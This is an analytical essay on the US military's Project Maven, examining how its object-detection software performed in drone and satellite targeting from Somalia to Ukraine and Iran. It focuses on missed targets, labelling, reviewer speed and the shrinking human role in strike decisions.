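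The Somalia deployment may be the same as the ScanEagle trial. In May 2018 Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, told a Washington conference that the first algorithm had gone to Africa Command, whose area includes Somalia. According to C4ISRNET, a defence trade publication, he said staff there had retrained it six times in five days, which is very close to Shanahan's figure of six refinements in about eight days. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, also dates the Somalia deployment to 2017. The match is only an inference, and the team could have sent software to two places at nearly the same time. If there was only one deployment, the operators in Somalia stopped using the same software that Defense One reported as about 80% correct.

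The special operators disconnected the software for several reasons. The algorithms worked poorly with the older computer systems at the base. Their marks appeared on everything, and the flickering distracted people trying to watch the video. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, the early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. Kraus quotes Manson's remark that the software "may as well have been in a closet".

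Maven then sent a contractor who understood the work of watching drone feeds. The contractor worked alongside the operators, in effect as free labour, and encouraged them to try the algorithms again and adjust how they used them. Over time, the operators found that the software could sometimes help.

While the software was disconnected, the operators searched the whole picture by eye. They may have missed targets, but the software could not have been the cause. They could start neglecting unmarked areas because of it only after the contractor had persuaded them that its marks were worth looking at.

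### Why the marks flickered

Manson told Hendrix that the algorithms flickered because they assessed each frame of the video separately. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a man standing in a field scores 0.52, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.49 in four successive frames. He has hardly moved, but the box around him appears, disappears, reappears and disappears again in little more than a tenth of a second. A slight camera shake or noise in the video signal can change the score that much.

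If the network marks an object in a share *p* of frames, and each frame is an independent trial, the chance that its box switches on or off from one frame to the next is

2*p*(1 − *p*)

If frames were independent, the marker on an object that the network detects in 70% of frames would switch on or off between 42% of consecutive frames, or more than 12 times a second at 30 frames a second. For an object detected in 99% of frames, the figure would be about 2%, or less than one switch a second. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so real flicker is slower, but it is still worst for the objects whose detection is least certain, which are also the ones an analyst most needs to examine calmly.

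Engineers usually deal with flicker by adding a tracking program. The program uses an object's recent positions to predict where it will be in the next frame, and links a box found near that point to the earlier ones. It can keep the box on the screen when the network misses the object for a few frames, and hold back a new box until the network has marked the same object several times. Shanahan's description of the December trial included tracking, so perhaps the early software had a tracker that couldn't cope with so many gaps.

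Tracking can make the display steadier but reduce recall. For example, the program might show a box only if the network has marked the object in at least three of the last five frames. The table uses invented probabilities, and it treats the frames as independent to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Object | Chance of a mark in one frame | Marked at least once in five frames | Marked at least three times in five |
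|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in the open | 70% | 99.8% | 84% |
| Person under a tree | 20% | 67% | 6% |
| Rock shaped like a person | 10% | 41% | 0.9% |

The rule removes nearly all the marks on the rock, but also most of the marks on the person under the tree. An analyst who had complained about flicker would probably like the new display, and would have no way of noticing what the rule had removed.

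### Many frames, few separate looks

A minute of video has 1,800 frames, but successive frames are so alike that the network gets far fewer independent chances to mark a person. A network with a 5% chance of marking a well-hidden man in any one frame would almost certainly mark him at least once in that minute if the frames were independent.

But the leaves covering the man stay in the way until the drone circles to another side, the camera zooms in or he moves. If one of these happens every ten seconds, a minute of video gives the network only about six separate looks and a 26% chance of marking him at least once.

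In video with 1,800 frames a minute, a network that wrongly marks something in one frame out of a hundred would put 18 false marks on the screen each minute. This may partly explain why the operators in Somalia saw marks everywhere.

A network that judges each frame separately also cannot use movement, which is one of the main advantages of video over a photograph. A person watching the feed may notice a dark patch because it moves while the bushes around it are still. The network has to recognise the patch from its shape and shade alone.

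### A box or a blob

The operators and the contractor also had to decide what a mark should look like. Manson told Hendrix that they could use a box, which leaves the object visible, or a blob, which might cover something on a person's shoulder, such as a weapon.

This mattered because an analyst who confirms a detection has to judge the pixels under the mark. A person filmed from a drone may be only a couple of dozen pixels tall, with a rifle showing as a thin line. If a blob covers that line, the analyst can still agree that a person is there but can no longer see whether the person is armed. A blob could also hide a second person standing close to the first, so a correct detection would cause the analyst to miss a target.

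Boxes cause a milder version of the same problem. When the software marks everything, the boxes' outlines overlap and cover parts of the picture, and an analyst may need to turn them off to see what is there.

### The person in the bushes

During a live US raid, an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Manson told Hendrix that even the person supposed to be promoting Maven had thought it would never work. She said the incident began to change the minds of Maven's sceptical supporters, although the software remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

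The incident is good evidence that a detector can, when it matters, find a person whom trained people have missed. It is also evidence against treating searching by eye as a safe standard. Manson told Hendrix that no human had "yet" spotted the person, so the screeners might have done so later, but a few seconds can matter greatly in a raid.

We can't tell from this story how often the software missed people. The story exists because the software made a mark and somebody confirmed it. If a screener had spotted a gunman the software failed to mark, it probably wouldn't have become a story, because spotting people was the screener's ordinary work. If both had missed him, nobody might ever have known.

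Floyd came closest to giving a count, saying in May 2018 that "a couple of times already" in the field the algorithm had picked up things the human eye missed. By then, Maven had reached six locations. C4ISRNET's report doesn't include a count of things that people saw and the algorithm missed, so the two can't be compared.

Kraus adds that, even with this success, Maven's detections were incorrect more than half the time. That puts precision below 50%, which is hard to reconcile with Defense One's 80%. The two figures may come from different months, software versions, thresholds or definitions of a correct detection. Officials may also have given Defense One a favourable number. Kraus doesn't date the lower figure or explain how it was measured, and, like any precision figure, it doesn't measure how many people the software missed.

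Low precision may be tolerable during a raid, when a false alarm takes only a glance to dismiss and a missed gunman may kill someone. It is much less tolerable over a ten-hour shift of watching a road. Floyd described a confidence slider that let operators make this trade-off themselves. He said some might want only marks with a score of at least 80%, while others might go down to 20% to get hits that a human wouldn't normally see. Two teams using the same network could therefore have had very different rates of false alarms and missed targets, and a single percentage for "Maven" would not have described either team's results.

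### Retraining for each new place

Officials acknowledged that the software had trouble in unfamiliar places. Shanahan told Defense One that the first deployment area had more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that hadn't appeared in some training videos. He considered the first five days in a real location essential for refining the algorithm. Floyd compared the software to a young airman on the first day of a job and expected to need different algorithms for different regions.

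Floyd also explained how the algorithm was retrained. If it mistook a palm tree for a person, the analyst pressed an on-screen button labelled "train AI", and the software saved the frames just before and after the mistake. Staff sent the clip out of the theatre, people relabelled it, and the developer retrained the algorithm and returned it to the field. The team had expected this to take a long time, but he said it could take a day or less.

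This works very well for removing false alarms but less well for correcting misses, because an analyst can press the button when she sees a box around a palm tree, but not when neither she nor the software has noticed a person. Some missed people would still have entered the training data, since whoever relabelled a clip could have labelled everyone in it. But the clips came from moments when an analyst had spotted an error, so video in which a person went unnoticed and nothing else was flagged would probably never have reached the labellers.

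The labels also had problems. Floyd praised the airmen who labelled data while they waited for their security clearances. But Manson told The Wire China that the work of volunteers from the military services was inconsistent and not good enough, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Maven later turned to commercial labelling firms, with mixed results.

Bad labels can hide missed targets. If a labeller overlooks a man under a tree, the network learns to treat that patch as background. And if testers score the network against the same labels, its failure to mark the man counts as correct.

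Retraining also had to start again in each new place. *Point, click, destroy* describes software in Afghanistan in 2018 that identified trees as people and rocks as buildings, and performance later fell sharply in the Philippines and Ukraine. Fast retraining helps only once the software is in use and making mistakes, so errors are likely to be worst in the first days of an operation.

Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven day to day, accepted this risk deliberately. According to Manson in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Cukor argued that the military could improve AI and learn to trust it only by using it on the battlefield before it was ready. This was reasonable from an engineering standpoint, since archived footage had evidently failed to prepare the software for battlefield use. The early field reports therefore describe software that its developers were still changing,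 sometimes daily, rather than a fixed system.

### No baseline for people

Manson told The Wire China that the team struggled to test how accurate an algorithm was, partly because the team had no baseline for human performance. Without one, it couldn't easily tell whether software that missed half the people in a video was worse than the analysts it was supposed to help. She also said that the algorithms were often very poor at detecting the objects they were meant to find, but she gave no figure for how many they missed.

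Human performance was far from perfect. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a case in which five people watched one screen all day and still missed a lot. Much of the video went unwatched. Manson told The Verge that the military sometimes analysed as little as 4% of what it collected (*How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, 2026).

The best argument for using even a weak detector is that analysts watch only 4% of the footage. If objects are spread evenly through the footage and analysts find 90% of those in the part they watch, they find 3.6% of all the objects. A detector that ran on all the footage and marked only 30% of the objects would do far better, even after analysts wrongly rejected a few. Analysts presumably chose the most important 4%, so the real advantage would be smaller. The argument also applies only to footage that nobody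 would otherwise have watched, so it doesn't justify watching a live raid less carefully because the software is running.

*Point, click, destroy* includes one direct comparison between an analyst and Maven. Just before a US drone strike, the analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team ran Maven on the same video, the software detected the shepherd in less than a second.

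The comparison is useful because both sides had the same footage. But the team seems to have chosen the clip because the human had been slow, and the review doesn't include the number of other things the software marked in it. That number matters because a detector that marked everything would also find the shepherd quickly. Since the team could replay old video, it could have established a baseline by auditing randomly chosen clips blind and counting what the software and the original analysts had each missed.

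The people who gave these accounts also had reasons to make Maven look good. Shanahan wanted it to bring AI into the rest of the Pentagon, and Allen (2017) quotes him calling it "that pilot project, that pathfinder, that spark". Kraus notes that readers might wonder whether Manson sometimes received a curated view, though he finds her consistently neutral. The interviews and reviews don't independently confirm her book, since nearly all the details from Somalia became public through her reporting. The embarrassing details are probably the most reliable, because insiders who believed in Maven had little reason to invent the flicker or the flying school buses.

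We also can't infer much about Maven's performance from its growth. Kraus reports that Maven reached over 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, while many potential users remained reluctant.

A journalistic investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives figures from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. In the two years before Maven arrived, Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes in Somalia, with at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it documented 153 alleged strikes, with at least 79 civilian deaths.

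Deaths per strike therefore rose from about 0.4 to 0.5, but Maven may not have been the cause. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. Even if the rise could be reliably linked to Maven, the kind of error responsible would still be unknown. Civilians can die because someone mistakes them for fighters, or because nobody has noticed them, as happened with the shepherd during his first 40 seconds on screen.

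Civilians can also die after software correctly detects a vehicle. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises another case from the same investigation. During the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends. A ground commander then called in an attack. The friends were killed and the labourer lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

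## Field reports from satellite imagery and targeting cells since 2020

Maven detected the car in Syria in drone video. In 2020, Kraus writes, it also began training models on satellite photographs, because satellites are harder than drones to shoot down or jam. That same year, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing whether Maven Smart System could help it choose targets. The corps commands the 82nd and 101st Airborne Divisions, among others, and is often the first that the Army sends in a crisis.

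Breaking Defense reported a Tufts University professor's remark that Maven's team had built its technology to track terrorists and was now preparing it for war against advanced states. A team hunting a terrorist may watch one compound for days, but an army corps facing Russian forces has to find hundreds of vehicles, many of them hidden, across a whole region and can't watch any one spot for long.

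Nobody could search all the satellite imagery by eye. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's satellites. At that pace, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Without automated detection, most of this imagery would go unviewed, like the drone video that went unwatched. Targeting staff have a somewhat easier task because they concentrate on areas where they already expect the enemy.

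### The targeting screen

Maven Smart System's main display is a map. Manson, interviewed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, compares it to Google Earth with white dots, each giving an object's coordinates, elevation, description and whether it is friend or foe. In the images and video, a yellow box surrounds each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike areas, according to Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg article.

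Candidates go to a workbench, a queue where staff approve, reject and rank them. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which the user can compare the weapons near a selected target by distance, fuel and time to strike, and watch the result of the strike in the same program.

An analyst looking at the image may still spot a target that the detector missed, but the map has no dot for it. An empty valley on the map may mean that the detector found nothing there, that analysts rejected what it found, that cloud covered the valley, or that no satellite has passed over since yesterday. A commander can tell these apart only if the display also shows which ground the sensors covered and when.

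Missing blue outlines pose a different danger. The outlines presumably come from unit reports and lists of protected sites, not from a neural network, so a hospital that isn't on the list has no outline, and staff have to recognise it themselves.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The corps developed its version of the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in late 2020. It had run at least ten of them by the time Army Times published *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Staff practised the whole sequence of finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, discarding those they couldn't lawfully strike, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

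The most quoted result comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the work and watched one exercise in June 2023. She reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the US targeting cell for urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. Many consider that cell, which had more than 2,000 staff, the most efficient in US military history.

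Going from 2,000 people to 20 is a remarkable reduction if the two headcounts cover the same work, but they may not. The 2,000 could include people who supplied the Iraq cell with intelligence. The 20 leave out the employees of at least 21 software companies who built the system, some of whom sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Probasco doesn't specify whether the corps matched the older cell's speed, number of targets or accuracy. An exercise against practice targets is also easier than a war against people who are hiding. CSIS calls her comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, but it only quotes her passage and adds no second measurement.

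Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Twenty people working for an hour have 72,000 seconds between them, or 72 seconds for each decision. If an analyst and an officer both have to look at every target, they get 36 seconds each.

The exercises could also have measured recall, since the organisers knew how many practice targets they had put out and where. A contractor, the MORSE Corporation, tested the software continuously during development, so the results may well exist. Probasco deliberately leaves out details of a system in operational use, and her comparison of the two cells includes no count of false alarms or missed targets.

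She does report that the algorithms sometimes got worse. Soldiers noticed a decline when the weather changed, and developers worked with them to fix it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling, which she considers justified scepticism. This is sensible, but, like the "train AI" button, it works better for false alarms than for misses. If haze lowers every confidence score by 0.2, boxes disappear, and the screen looks much the same as if the enemy had driven away.

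The corps's leaders also had an incentive to focus on speed. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project there, judged it by how efficiently the corps could target rather than by whether the developers had met software milestones. This let the developers change direction, but targeting efficiency is much easier to measure than missed targets.

### Support for Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent people to Europe to help set up a targeting cell. Maven did badly at first because engineers had trained its computer vision on the Middle East and it now had to find Russian tanks in snow, Manson said in an interview on the radio programme Fresh Air. The transcript is archived under the title of another item in the same programme, *'Sueño Perro' pulls from the unused scraps of Iñárritu's groundbreaking film* (2026).

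Her account suggests that the main problem was low recall, since she says the system wasn't delivering the detections the Americans wanted. The failure was unusually easy to notice because a long line of Russian tanks was trying to reach Kyiv, and a detector that left it unmarked was plainly wrong. The team gathered more satellite images and used the line of tanks to retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight, as Manson says in Bateman and Manson. The column provided good examples of vehicles on roads, but it wouldn't have taught the team much about detecting a single launcher parked under trees.

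The system could also lose targets after the detector had marked them. It often took eight seconds to respond because data crossed the Atlantic up to four times, and packets were sometimes dropped on the way. A correct detection that never arrives lowers final recall as much as one that an analyst wrongly rejects.

By May, after fixing some of these problems, the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest". Kraus writes that these often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The Americans avoided the word "target" because they didn't want to appear to be fighting Russia directly, and Ukraine made the decision to strike. With Maven's help, the corps passed along 70 points of interest on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Kraus takes these numbers from Manson's book. He doesn't give an earlier rate for comparison or report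 how many points turned out to be wrong.

Even the record day averaged only one point every five and a half minutes over 24 hours. Staff may have examined many more candidates than they forwarded, so this average isn't the time they spent on each one.

In one case, the Ukrainians hit a Russian mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans had identified it. Manson told Fresh Air that such launchers could look like ordinary trucks in the Ukrainians' own information, and that the Americans asked them to trust the US identification. This is good evidence that US intelligence was useful, but weaker evidence about detection, because the Ukrainians had apparently already found some of these vehicles and needed help identifying them. Manson also doesn't specify whether a neural network or an analyst recognised them.

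Ukraine also offered an unusual chance to check Maven against a separate search of the same ground. Ukrainian units were finding Russian vehicles with their own drones and scouts, and analysts could have counted how many of those vehicles Maven had marked in recent satellite images. Neither Kraus's review nor Manson's interviews mention such a comparison.

In 2023, after the retraining, a senior commander using Maven Smart System gave it a C-plus. The grade was for the whole system, so it could reflect the software's design as much as its detections.

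### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

In the February 2024 Bloomberg article, a targeting officer estimated that he could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. He described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) summarises a later interview in which Manson describes an artillery targeter who seems to be the same man. He was sceptical at first but changed his mind, and he had little insight into why the machine had flagged each target.

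The officer had two minutes for each target at 30 targets an hour, and 45 seconds at 80 an hour. Both rates are one man's estimates of his own work, and 80 is his best rate, not his average. He did not say how many targets he had wrongly accepted or rejected.

Much of the two minutes the officer used to spend on each target may have gone on clerical work, so the cut to 45 seconds doesn't necessarily mean he thought about each one for less than half as long. Drew Cukor, who ran Maven until 2021, told an interviewer that before such tools his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If the officer used to spend 90 seconds copying coordinates between programs, he had 30 seconds left to judge the target, and software that did all the copying would give him 45. But if he used to spend only 30 seconds copying, his time for judgement would have fallen from 90 seconds to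 45.

His rhythm doesn't prove that he was careless either. If 95% of the targets in his queue are real, an attentive officer will accept three in a row about 86% of the time. But he would have less than a 2% chance of meeting 80 real targets in a row, so an hour without a rejection would be suspicious. His rejection rate, which the corps's software could presumably produce in moments, would be much more useful than his speed. Bloomberg also reported that the corps's people correctly identified tanks 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but this comparison didn't test the officer's queue.

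Forty-five seconds per target left the officer very little time to look for targets that Maven had missed. At half a minute per tile, the search speed assumed for the earlier examples, he could search one and a half tiles of a satellite image before the next target was due. He may not have needed to, because an analyst might already have done so earlier in the process. But if the analyst had also looked only at the yellow boxes, the officer would have had neither the time nor any particular reason to look elsewhere.

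### Targets per day

Reported figures for the system as a whole are larger. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports from a published excerpt of Manson's book that US forces hit fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven's computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after the military added large language models. GZERO Media, however, gives 1,000 and 5,000 as the numbers of targets the system could process in a day. CSIS cites an anonymous NGA official in the same book as saying that computer vision increased targeting speed tenfold and that it later rose a further fivefold.

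The claims about hitting targets, processing them and working faster differ in meaning but seem to be versions of a single claim. All of them go back to Manson's book, and Hvylya and CSIS both trace the figures to NGA officials, whose agency supplies the detections. "Process" is the most plausible wording, because if US forces had hit 5,000 targets a day, they would have hit 190,000 in the first 38 days of the 2026 war against Iran, whereas the White House counted just over 13,000.

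The fivefold increase probably has little to do with finding more targets. Manson told Bateman that language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but don't find targets in images. A former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. However, a model that reads only the list of detections can't identify a vehicle the detector missed.

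The baseline of fewer than 100 a day is doubtful too. CSIS writes that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before Maven Smart System. Fresh Air's presenter described the same day as nearly double the scale of the opening campaign against Iraq in 2003. If so, the military could already strike more than 500 targets in a day without Maven. Both accounts could be right if the baseline counts only targets that staff found and processed that day and the 2003 strikes relied on months of planning, but neither account makes this distinction.

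Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a larger claim in a television interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that in 2003, 50 to 100 people spent six months planning for about 1,000 targets, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, planners became at least 1,300 times more productive. If that one person worked 12 hours a day for 14 days, each target would have taken about five minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product and gave no count of errors, so his claim is better treated as a sales pitch than as a measurement.

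The public figures are easier to compare when converted into the time one officer would need to sign off the targets, at 45 seconds per target.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from | Baseline | One officer's time at 45 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 an hour | Targets one officer signs off | The officer, quoted by Bloomberg | 30 an hour without Maven | 1 hour |
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | Army leaders' goal, from Probasco | None given | 12.5 hours |
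| 267 in a day | Points of interest passed to Ukraine | Manson's book, from Kraus | 70 on some other days | 3.3 hours |
| 5,000 a day | Targets the system can process | NGA officials, from Hvylya | Under 100, later 1,000 | 62.5 hours |
| 1,000 in a day | Targets struck on the first day in Iran | US Central Command | Disputed | 12.5 hours |

At the officer's best speed, eight people working eight-hour shifts could sign off 5,000 targets a day. At his speed without Maven, it would take 21 people. A claimed capacity of 5,000 could therefore be met without skipping the human check, but it would need a steady supply of people who can make a sound decision every 45 seconds for eight hours.

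### The war against Iran

Before 2026, Manson knew of only one large operation in which US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had used the system. In February 2024, it helped staff narrow down some of the 85 targets that US forces struck in Iraq and Syria in reprisal for the deaths of three Americans.

US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran and had struck roughly 6,000 by the tenth. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives the White House's total of more than 13,000 over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's defence industry. The White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate, but the New York Times and other outlets reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

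We don't know how many of the 13,000 began as a detection in an image. Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said only that AI tools helped his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". A spokesperson told Manson that the tools helped generate points of interest. Planners would have known many fixed sites, such as airfields and factories, long before the war, and a neural network is most useful for finding vehicles that move. Manson told Hendrix that the first day's thousand strikes were not necessarily because of AI.

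Strike totals also leave out the targets the Americans missed. The missiles Iran kept firing could provide evidence of these targets, because each came from a launcher that had survived until then. No public review has traced those launchers back to earlier satellite images.

On the first day of the war, 28 February, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, the New York Times reported that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. Central Command's preliminary assessment was that US intelligence maps didn't show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Officials told the Times that the cause was human error and was unlikely to have been new technology.

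Klare also writes that the school had been on an AI-generated target list, but he calls AI's role in the strike unclear. No findings reported by May 2026 attributed the strike to a detection in an image. If the preliminary assessment is right, a more accurate detector might not have helped, because the error was in the record of the building's use.

### Final decisions and cross-checking

The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. The software makes it easier to check a detection against other intelligence. According to CSIS, analysts once had to consult separate systems, sometimes working from printouts at terminals in different places. They can now compare drone video, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. By 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources.

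According to GZERO Media's summary, Manson argues that the process is now so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. She told Hendrix that the system's builders counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a human. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of these, and the human was becoming a supervisor at a fourth. She learned this in 2023 and 2024, so the balance may have shifted since. Officials often promise that there will always be a human in the loop, but she notes that Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean supervision.

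Both sides could be right, because a commander can personally approve every strike and still depend on a detection that nobody has had time to compare with anything else. The 179 sources don't help much if only one of them covers the truck being targeted, or if several repeat the same report. If 20 of every 100 detections are false, and a radar image would wrongly support one in five of those, an independent radar check would leave four false detections. Checking against a second database that had copied the first would leave all 20.

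Cross-checking can also reveal missed targets, though usually by accident. A radar satellite image of a marked truck also shows the ground around it. If someone searches the whole image, they may find a launcher that the first detector missed, but they won't if they only check whether the truck is there.

General Chris Donahue, who led the corps during its early support for Ukraine, expects the human role to shrink further. According to Kraus, he agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and told her, "Ultimately all this stuff will become automated." If software accepted and rejected detections instead of people, the military would lose its most routine source of information about false alarms, the rate at which people reject what the detector has marked.

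Supporters of the system told Manson that it makes decisions easier to audit because every piece of data is tagged and investigators can trace it. The military could use these records to work out how long staff spent on each target and how many sources they consulted. Manson told Hendrix that the public would need this information to judge whether staff were vetting targets adequately.

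## What the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says about its review workflow

NGA's networks supply the detections that targeting staff see, and the agency's own analysts use them too. Officials have described the analysts' work in speeches and interviews, usually in a sentence or two. The clearest account comes from Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, who spoke at a technology conference on 16 June 2026. MeriTalk quotes him on what an analyst does with a new image: "the first thing I've done is run computer vision through it". Computer vision helps the analyst know which images to look at, and the analyst works out what they mean. NGA then structures the analyst's observations and feeds them back into its AI systems, which Baker called a "virtuous data cycle".

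NGA's own analysts started using Maven later than the military commands did. In *The next year of AI target analysis*, Poulson reports that Trey Treadwell, NGA's associate director for capabilities, told an audience in January 2025 that the agency had begun significantly integrating Maven into its own systems only months earlier. He said this was partly because the original software ran on the military's network for secret material.

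### Which images an analyst opens

In the earlier examples, an analyst had each image on her screen and could search around the boxes. If computer vision also selects which images she opens, she will never see some of the targets it fails to mark.

Suppose the detector again marks 700 of 1,000 vehicles. Of the 300 it misses, 180 are in images with at least one detection and 120 are in images with none. If an analyst finds 40% of the unmarked vehicles in the images she opens, she will find 120 by opening every image, but only 72 by opening just the images with detections. Final recall falls from 78.5% to 73.7%, and all the additional missed vehicles are in images where the detector marked nothing, such as an image of a single launcher in a forest.

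Baker's remark does not make clear whether analysts skip images without detections or just open them later. The difference shrinks as the backlog grows, because an analyst who works down a ranked list may never reach the bottom. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, NGA's director since November 2025, told a House subcommittee that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026). She said that computer vision lets analysts "rapidly triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence", where triage means choosing what to look at first.

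Her predecessor, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, was more explicit about images that nobody is viewing. In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), he describes models that detect anomalies "while we might be asleep or while we're not looking at a particular image". This is an advantage because the models can detect things in images that nobody has opened. But if a model finds nothing in one of those images, nobody has a particular reason to open it.

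NGA analysts monitor known sites and also conduct broad-area search, in which they look for objects at unknown locations across a large region. An analyst who checks an air base every week may know that it usually holds 12 bombers, and will look again if the detector marks nine. An analyst searching a thousand square kilometres of forest has no expected count to compare with, so the detector's misses are hardest to notice there. Broad-area search is also the work for which the agency most needs the detector.

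The targets are also small. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the object NGA has to identify fills about 0.02% of the field of view, whereas a traveller's face fills about 80% of the picture at an airport passport camera. A vehicle 24 pixels long and 10 wide would fill 0.02% of an image about 1,100 pixels square, which is roughly one screenful. It would fill a far smaller share of a whole satellite scene.

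Software may also filter detections before an analyst sees them. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that NGA was using AI to help sift the "millions of detects" it gets each day. Reviewing two million detections at ten seconds each would take about 700 people an eight-hour shift. He didn't explain what the sifting involves. If the software only groups repeated detections of the same ship, no targets are lost, but if it discards detections that seem unimportant, it can also discard real targets. In the running example, sifting that kept 95% of the 700 correct detections would leave 665 for the analysts. If they accepted 95% of those, 632 would remain, and final recall without any searching by eye would fall from 66.5% to 63.2%.

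Detections can also influence where satellites look next. NGA wants a service that continuously offers options to the people who task satellites, based on standing needs, new events and other factors. A launcher may prompt another pass only if the detector marks it. Standing needs partly make up for missed detections, because satellites will keep photographing important sites whether or not the detector marks anything there.

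### Turning what analysts see into data

NGA calls the records that Baker described "structured observation management". Imagery analysts traditionally wrote reports on what they saw, and software can't easily count or compare observations in that form. Esri, a mapping-software company, describes structured observation management as a framework that standardises how analysts record observations from different sensors. Esri's product lets analysts locate and identify an object and save the result in a shared database.

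For the rail yard with two tanks, an invented record might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Coordinates of the northern siding |
| Time | 09:14, 3 May |
| Sensor | Optical satellite |
| Object | Tank |
| Count | 1 |
| Analyst's confidence | High |

With thousands of such records, an analyst can find out how many tanks have passed through the yard each week since March. NGA has wanted to automate this recording for years. In Trajectory Magazine's *NGA Seeks to Achieve Object Contextualization* (2017), Sue Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, said most of it was manual and collecting data took 10% of an analyst's week. Her colleague Bryan Weaver said analysts might go from asking where the tanks were to asking whether the adversary was about to invade.

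A false entry may lead analysts to expect an attack that isn't coming. A missing entry is harder to deal with because neither the database nor the review log has any trace of it. The record above shows one tank, although the image contains two. A later analyst would need to know whether someone had searched the whole yard and found one tank, or had confirmed the only box on the screen without searching further.

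NGA could solve much of this by storing the outline of the area each analyst searched and the kinds of objects she was looking for. The entry "searched for tanks, found none" would then be a real negative observation. Neither Baker's remarks nor NGA's description of its AI work mentions such a record.

### Who labels the training images

SpaceNews reported in 2024 that Maven had relied on contractors for years to label its training images. NGA wanted its own analysts to label images as part of their ordinary jobs, through ASPEN, a programme that began in 2023 to modernise the agency's software for producing intelligence. Mark Munsell, then NGA's director of data and digital innovation, said analysts were already annotating imagery all day.

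Contractors are still important, however. NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years, and called it the agency's largest labelling effort to date. According to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025), NGA awarded the contract to Enabled Intelligence, an AI startup, in September 2025, for three years with an option for four more. The labels will be used to train models to pick out targets in satellite images, among other tasks, according to Breaking Defense.

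Analysts and contractors probably label images differently. Analysts know far more about military equipment, but they label images while trying to answer a question. An analyst whose commander has asked about air defences may record one launcher and leave 40 trucks unmarked. Contractors may not recognise the launcher, but their employer can pay them to search the entire image and box every truck.

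The analyst's records also need to be converted into labels. She may have written "six tanks, northern siding" at a single point on the map, but a detector needs a box around each tank. NGA lists better conversion of structured observations into labels among its aims, which suggests it isn't yet satisfied with the process.

Some units can train models themselves with GAMBLER, an NGA system for troops in the field. Whitworth said that it lets them train a new model for a particular need in hours or days instead of months. This is very useful if an unfamiliar vehicle appears. But a team working that quickly probably has few labelled images, so each missing label will matter more.

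### How a missed target becomes background

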